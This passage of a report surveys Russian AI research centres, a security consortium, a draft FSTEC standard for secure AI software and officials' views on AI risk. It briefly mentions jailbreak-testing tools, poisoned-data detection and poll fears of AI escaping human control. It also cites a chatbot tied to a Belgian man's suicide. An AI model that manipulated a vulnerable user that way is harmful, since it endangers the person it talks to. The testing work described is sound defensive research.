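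"Security" again meant using AI to protect something else, here industrial sites. But the center had one project on the safety of a machine's own behavior, a route planner for drones in unfamiliar places. A global planner changes the intended route if it passes through or too close to an obstacle, while a local planner repeatedly predicts the drone's motion a short way ahead and chooses a path the drone can physically fly. The team designed the system for slow maneuvers and left fast flight for later.

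Kornaev and colleagues also mentioned research on testing AI models, but the paper they cited for it is about choosing and ordering test cases, a standard problem in testing ordinary software.

By November 2023 the center had turned its algorithms into six products, covering materials, energy-site security, warehouses, vehicle maintenance, medical images and search for Russian-made goods. It had also held an international school on AI ethics.

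### MIPT: conversation and driverless vehicles

MIPT's center worked with Sberbank on digital assistants and on control systems for driverless vehicles. A rule-based assistant is predictable, but nobody can write rules for every conversation. Kondratyev and colleagues warned that a purely probabilistic system is harder to interpret and control, so they combined the two approaches and used explicit goals to steer the conversation. They also wrote that models combining text, images and sound are extremely hard for people to analyze, and suggested probing, a technique for finding out what different parts of a network specialize in.

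The center was developing vehicle software that builds a map from camera images while locating the vehicle on it. The aim was to improve navigation in varied weather and surroundings, which can cause vision systems to fail. By October 2022 the team had an intermediate version of the algorithms and a prototype of the camera unit.

### What the directors said about risk

Two of the five directors, Kuleev and Boukhanovsky, spoke on the KazanForum panel about whether AI will replace people. Realnoe Vremya concluded that nobody need worry about AI replacing humans soon. Kuleev argued that, for the moment, it was easier and cheaper to have people do many tasks. Boukhanovsky said that his center's technologies help creative workers and do not replace them. Kuleev's argument holds only until AI becomes cheaper. Boukhanovsky described what his center intended, but an employer who needs 16 times less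 labor to plan an oil field may employ fewer planners.

Both were talking about jobs, not about AI that escapes control or causes a catastrophe. Boukhanovsky had come closer to a general view of AI's reliability in his 2022 report. He wrote that as decisions involve more factors, even those of qualified specialists can be considered only conditionally sound, "not to mention AI systems". He proposed using more AI to check decisions made by people and by other programs. At KazanForum he added that tasks without uncertainty do not need AI. If so, people will use AI mainly where they have no certain answer to check it against, and the checking algorithms will not have one either.

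### Outside assessments

In November 2023, Innopolis University, ITMO and HSE presented two years of results to an AI working group at ANO Digital Economy, a Russian nonprofit that connects technology companies with the government. The nonprofit's account, *Innopolis University, ITMO and HSE presented the results of AI research* (2023), describes a discussion of the centers' presentations, not an audit or technical test of their software.

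The group was mainly concerned with how research reaches the market. It wanted a clear point at which public funding for an Innopolis product would end and a separate company would take over. It also wanted to know how to count the licenses the center had sold. Iskander Bariev, the university's deputy director, replied that Innopolis was working on defining that point and on commercializing its products. ITMO's center complained that partners disliked receiving a license for only one part of a larger product, and that a "culture of cancellation" made it harder to publish in leading journals.

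The group came closest to addressing safety in its response to HSE. To help the center overcome obstacles, it recommended a new body to certify and insure AI products and to set criteria for how well they work. An insurer that must pay for failures has a reason to measure how often a system fails, so this could have done more for reliability than another research project. But the group proposed it as a way to get products into use, alongside faster approval of changes to the center's plans and more grant money for computing.

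In June 2025 Chernyshenko, speaking for the government, called the research centers "an excellent investment" and said that the first six had worked on strong, trustworthy and ethical AI. He had chaired the group that chose them, so this was hardly an independent judgment. His description is also misleading about these five centers, whose reports are mostly about oil fields, banking, warehouses and other business uses.

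## New programs, draft standards and statements on AI risk, 2025–2026

In June 2025 all six original hosts won new grants, and Lomonosov Moscow State University joined them. According to Skoltech, each winner was to receive about 301 million rubles for 2025 and 375 million for 2026, and industrial partners had to cover at least 30% of each year's budget. The grants total about 4.7 billion rubles of state money for seven centers over two years, compared with the 5.4 billion announced for the first six in 2021. Another round, held between those of 2021 and 2025, paid for applied research in health care, transportation, industry and smart cities.

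The third round listed kinds of technology, whereas the 2021 competition had mostly listed branches of the economy. The new list included large foundation models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks; generative models; multi-agent systems, in which several AI programs divide up a job; and "elements of strong AI". Tatyana Soyuznova, director of the Strategic Agency that manages the grants, described their subject as "strong, trustworthy, multi-agent AI". On paper, this made trust part of every center's job, not only that of ISP RAS.

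Chernyshenko also measured success against President Putin's goal that Russian researchers publish at least 450 papers at top conferences by 2030. The centers already account for nearly half of the country's AI research output. Such a target rewards reliability research that leads to papers, but not routine product testing before release.

### Skoltech, HSE and ITMO turn to agents

Burnaev's center at Skoltech is building a library of AI agents for engineers, with another AI program to manage them. The agents are meant to handle tasks ranging from looking up data to producing and checking technical drawings. For 2025 the center planned the basic architecture, a trial of automatic code correction, and a study of ways to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. A prototype that generates and validates drawings was due in 2026. Before the work began,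 Skoltech published estimates that the system would cut software testing time by up to 50% and design costs by up to 30%.

Reliability is harder to achieve with long chains of agents. If agents get each of a drawing's 20 steps right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all 20 steps will be right in only 67% of cases. A checker that catches nine errors out of ten raises this to 96%. However, a checker that runs on the same language model as the other agents may make the same mistakes and so catch far fewer. The center also planned to study models that combine machine learning with physics, which could make better checkers because physical formulas, such as one for the pressure in a pipe, are not subject to a language model's errors.

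Skoltech (2025) reported that participants in a planning session there in October 2025 wanted developers of multi-agent systems to monitor quality, make decisions traceable, run regular stress tests and put a human in charge of risky steps. Mirko Farina, one of the speakers, wanted such tests to be run by an independent "red team", a group that attacks a system to find its weak points. These requirements are more specific than the center's June program, but Skoltech did not name anyone who would check that its own agents met them. The center does have a Laboratory for Reliable, Adaptive, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, and Skoltech's *Ivan Tyukin* lists Tyukin as a head of research there.

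Naumov's center at HSE is now called the Centre for Optimisation and Adaptation of Large Fundamental Models. Its main aim is to make large models cheaper to train, run and adapt. The university also promises "secure AI agents" for medicine, education and banking, and tools that protect models from attacks and manipulation. HSE University's *Research Directions* adds a more ambitious aim, to create conditions for developing strong AI.

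The center's safety commitments are more modest. HSE University's *Ethics and Trusted AI* names two risks of products built on large language models: errors by the model, and biased assessments caused by flaws in its training data or in the documents it consults. The center addresses errors by monitoring the models' quality and bias by periodically updating the data. Updating will not remove a bias if the new texts come from the same sources as the old ones. The center is also developing software to detect poisoned training data and to stop outsiders from copying a model.

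The two risks do not include an agent taking an action nobody wanted. This is a serious omission for a center building agents for banks and hospitals. An agent with access to a customer's account can move money by mistake, which is more serious than a chatbot misleading the customer about the balance.

According to ITMO University's *Institute for Artificial Intelligence*, the university combined its AI laboratories in 2024 into an institute of about 400 people, which includes two federal research centers. In December 2025 the institute presented what the Institute of the Information Society's *IIS leader participated in the annual conference "AIMission"* (2025) called the first Russian system for creating multi-agent AI automatically. ITMO had earlier automated building single models. When software also designs the team of agents, engineers may not know in advance how the agents will interact,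 so developers depend more on testing the finished system.

### The consortium on AI security

ISP RAS has more influence than the other hosts on how Russia will test such systems, partly because it helped found a consortium for research on AI security. In January 2025, Avetisyan named the other founders as the Academy of Cryptography and a national technology center for digital cryptography. The Ministry of Digital Development supports the consortium, and companies and universities have joined it. The founders' background in cryptography may partly explain why the consortium treats AI mainly as something attackers will try to break.

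One of the consortium's groups deals with lists of threats and proposals for legal acts, and another with testing procedures. Vartan Padaryan of ISP RAS chairs the group on secure development. In *Secure Development of AI Technologies* (Padaryan, 2025) he listed its 23 members, including HSE, the bank VTB, several cybersecurity companies and the ministry.

In *AI Security* (2025), A. M. Shoitov of the ministry described a pilot project with the regions. A region fills in a questionnaire about an AI system it uses, and the consortium works out which threats apply. The region then hands over the system for testing or gives the testers access. If they find a weakness, the consortium recommends an existing remedy or develops a new one. The systems chosen included speech recognition in Novosibirsk, video recognition on Sakhalin, and a generative model called GosPrompt in Tatarstan. One consortium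 member, Gazinformservis, had already compiled a matrix of 61 threats and 141 available solutions. Shoitov did not present test results, so it is too early to say how many of the 61 threats the solutions stop in practice.

Padaryan's list of recommended tools also casts doubt on whether the ISP RAS center's products were finished. In January 2025, Avetisyan had listed tools the center developed in 2021–2024, including some for testing resistance to adversarial attacks, explaining models and detecting anomalies in data. In May, Padaryan wrote that ISP RAS was still developing tools for all three purposes. For the first two, the group was temporarily using open-source programs from abroad, such as RobustBench and Captum. Padaryan may have meant new versions for the consortium, but the simpler explanation is that the earlier tools were not ready for general use.

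For language models, Padaryan recommended Garak and JailbreakBench, which test whether specially written prompts can get around a model's restrictions. ISP RAS intended to gradually replace such open-source tools with trusted versions, as it had done with PyTorch and TensorFlow.

### The draft standard for secure AI software

In 2024 Avetisyan wrote that attempts to set standards for trusted AI had not succeeded. On May 13, 2026, three of his institute's staff presented a draft standard at a forum on trusted AI, in *Development of Secure Software That Implements AI Technologies* (Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov, 2026). One of them, Denis Turdakov, headed the institute's center by September 2025, according to Russian-Armenian University's *AI Foresight Session on Trusted AI to Take Place in Yerevan* (2025). It is unclear when he took over.

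ISP RAS wrote the draft for a technical committee of FSTEC, the federal service that regulates information security. The draft sets rules for how developers work, not for how well a finished AI system must perform. It applies to the model and its parameters, the software that runs the model, the filters that restrict its behavior, and additions such as document search, calls to other programs, and agents.

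The existing standard for secure software, GOST R 56939-2024, continues to cover ordinary software that uses AI for only some of its functions, such as a clinic's booking program that has a language model read patients' messages. Developers of such software would still have to consider AI-specific threats when they design and test it.

| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Set security requirements for the model itself; plan defenses against known attacks and continuous monitoring of the system in use |
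| Threat modeling | Take into account known weaknesses of AI and the ways attackers exploit them |
| Data | Protect the storage; check the data set with security tools; have more than one person label the same items |
| Training | Protect the training environment; use trusted machine learning frameworks; set measures of training quality |
| Testing | Simulate an attacker and check the quality of the model |

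The stages for data and training are new and apply Avetisyan's argument that checking code is not enough. The other three extend the existing standard. A developer who follows the data rules is more likely to notice a poisoned data set before training begins. But Padaryan and colleagues set no minimum score that a model must reach under attack, so two companies could follow the same steps and release models of very different reliability.

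The requirement to use trusted frameworks also creates a conflict of interest, because ISP RAS drafted it and supplies two such frameworks, TrustTorch and TrustFlow. The presentation lists both among the tools for meeting the standard. The conflict is more serious if other suppliers' frameworks cannot qualify.

By May 2026 one developer had tried out the draft. The three presenters hoped it would be adopted by the end of the year, but called that plan optimistic. The draft's current status is unclear. In July 2026 FSTEC updated its requirements in a related area, personal data protection, as CNews (2026) reported in *Russia to Introduce Requirements for Protecting Personal Data When Using AI*.

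### Should rules wait for tools?

Padaryan, Sosnina and Turdakov based the draft on the view that requirements for trusted systems should rest on existing technologies. They thought people were already ignoring proposals for self-regulation and other initiatives that had no clear criteria or means of checking. This worry is reasonable, since a company can, for example, claim to meet the official definition of trusted AI without changing anything.

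However, a rule can also prompt people to build the missing tool. Avetisyan himself had presented an example in January 2025. COMPL-AI, a program from the Swiss company LatticeFlow AI, ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, tests how well large language models meet the requirements of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. Its developers could not have designed these tests without the law's requirements. A spokesman for the European Commission welcomed the program as a first step toward turning those requirements into technical ones.

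In July 2026 the State Duma passed a law on support for AI development that provides for "sovereign" and "national" models, according to *How Russia Will Regulate AI to Support Spiritual and Moral Values* (CNews, 2026). Developers who want either status, and the state support that comes with it, will have to put their models through a test on traditional values, according to *Russian AI Models Will Have to Pass a Traditional Values Test* (SecurityLab, 2026). Some tools for this kind of testing predate the requirement, including the SLAVA benchmark, which tests models on politically sensitive questions.

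The institute's own draft covers generative models and agents, but its tools are more limited. The center's platform started with simpler cases, and by the spring of 2026 it could test models that classify images, video and tables. Support for text classifiers was still on the roadmap, along with defenses against data poisoning and privacy attacks.

For large language models, ISP RAS and RANEPA had a separate system, GRACE-LLM, which can run tests on more than 50 models. It rewords questions in more than ten ways without changing their meaning, so it can show whether a model's correct answers depend on familiar phrasing. This is an improvement on SLAVA alone, but as Padaryan and colleagues described them, neither system tests what an agent does once it can call other programs.

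The premise is weakest for the most dangerous uses. If no tool can show that a system is safe enough to run a power station, a regulator can forbid that use until such a tool exists. Avetisyan himself proposed such a restriction.

### Avetisyan on strong AI and human control

In his January 2025 talk, Avetisyan wrote that AI must not make final decisions where people's life or health depends on them. An inspector can enforce much of this without testing the model, by checking whether a doctor signed the diagnosis. But "final" is hard to define, because a doctor who approves 200 diagnoses a day without reading them has made the final decision only formally. Read strictly, the rule would also forbid driverless cars, for which MIPT's center was developing control systems, because no human can approve each turn of the wheel.

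Avetisyan illustrated the danger with a driverless car from the American company Cruise. In October 2023 another car in California knocked a pedestrian into its path. The Cruise car hit the person, stopped, and then drove on for six meters with the victim trapped underneath. He listed this under cybersecurity, but the accident involved no attacker. It better supports his broader claim in the same talk that cybersecurity is only part of what makes AI trusted. The other part, which he called "socio-humanitarian", covers manipulation of public opinion and individuals. His example was a Belgian man who killed himself in 2023 after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot.

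He wrote that existing AI was weak, meaning it could solve only the tasks it was programmed for, and that strong AI did not yet exist. This description was already inaccurate in January 2025. A language model learns to translate contracts, explain jokes and correct code from the same training, without being programmed separately for each task. As of late 2026, leading models can also plan and carry out software work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians could not.

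He said strong AI would plan, converse in natural language, think abstractly and solve problems at a human level. Current models do much of this, although unevenly. He also said that models are prone to errors and that distorted data can bias their results, and both are still true.

The mistake matters for testing. If a program does only what its programmers intended, testers can compare it with a specification. A general model has no complete list of tasks, so testers cannot try everything a user might ask of it, and it may have abilities that its developers have not discovered. The draft standard includes agents and requires monitoring after release, which suggests that his colleagues have taken this partly into account.

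Avetisyan came closest to discussing loss of control when he cited a December 2024 poll by the pollster VCIOM, which found that 38% of Russians did not trust AI. Among the reasons for distrust, 26% named the possibility that AI would escape human control, and 28% named failures and errors. "Many of these fears are justified!" he commented, but his slides do not specify which ones.

He also quoted the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. He chose a passage about making existing systems more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. He used it to support his own program, and his slides did not endorse the pause.

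The Ministry of Digital Development was more cautious about the idea. Shoitov's slides listed AI that changes its own algorithms without outside control under "fears" and loss of control over critical infrastructure under "specific risks".

By December 2026 Avetisyan was speaking mainly about deception. He told the audience at the Congress of Young Scientists in St. Petersburg that they could no longer trust their senses, and that anyone who thought otherwise had "already lost". *Because of AI, People Can No Longer Trust Their Senses* (RIA Novosti, 2026) reports that he applied this to video and audio and now also to chemistry, saying that people would be unable to notice differences even in food. The article gives no evidence for the food claim, so it is hard to assess.

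Avetisyan's main example, which he had already used in January 2025, was an employee in Hong Kong who sent about $25 million to criminals after a long video call with fake versions of the company's managers. He concluded that companies must change both their business processes and their approach to security. The example supports changing business processes, because a call back to a manager on a known number could have stopped the transfer even if the employee hadn't spotted the fakes.

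Since 2024, ISP RAS has also been working with the Steklov Mathematical Institute to develop digital watermarks, hidden marks that identify AI-generated content. Watermarks help when the company behind a generator adds them, but a criminal can choose one that doesn't add them.

### The other directors

Turdakov is the only center head whose position on regulation in this period is clear, because he co-authored the presentation on the draft standard. No statements from 2025 or 2026 on loss of control or superintelligence can be cited here for Burnaev, Naumov, Boukhanovsky or the heads of the MIPT and Innopolis centers, though they may well have made some in Russian-language interviews or lectures.

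The host institutions' announcements reveal little about the directors' views because they often quote other people. When Skoltech won its new grant, it quoted its president, Alexander Kuleshov, promising "reliable, explainable AI technologies". In 2025 Naumov's institute at HSE organized an international workshop on the future of AI, held under a presidential decree. HSE University named him as director but quoted only other participants. One of them, the chemist Michael Medvedev, argued that building scientific knowledge into models is a key way to make them reliable in fields where data is scarce.
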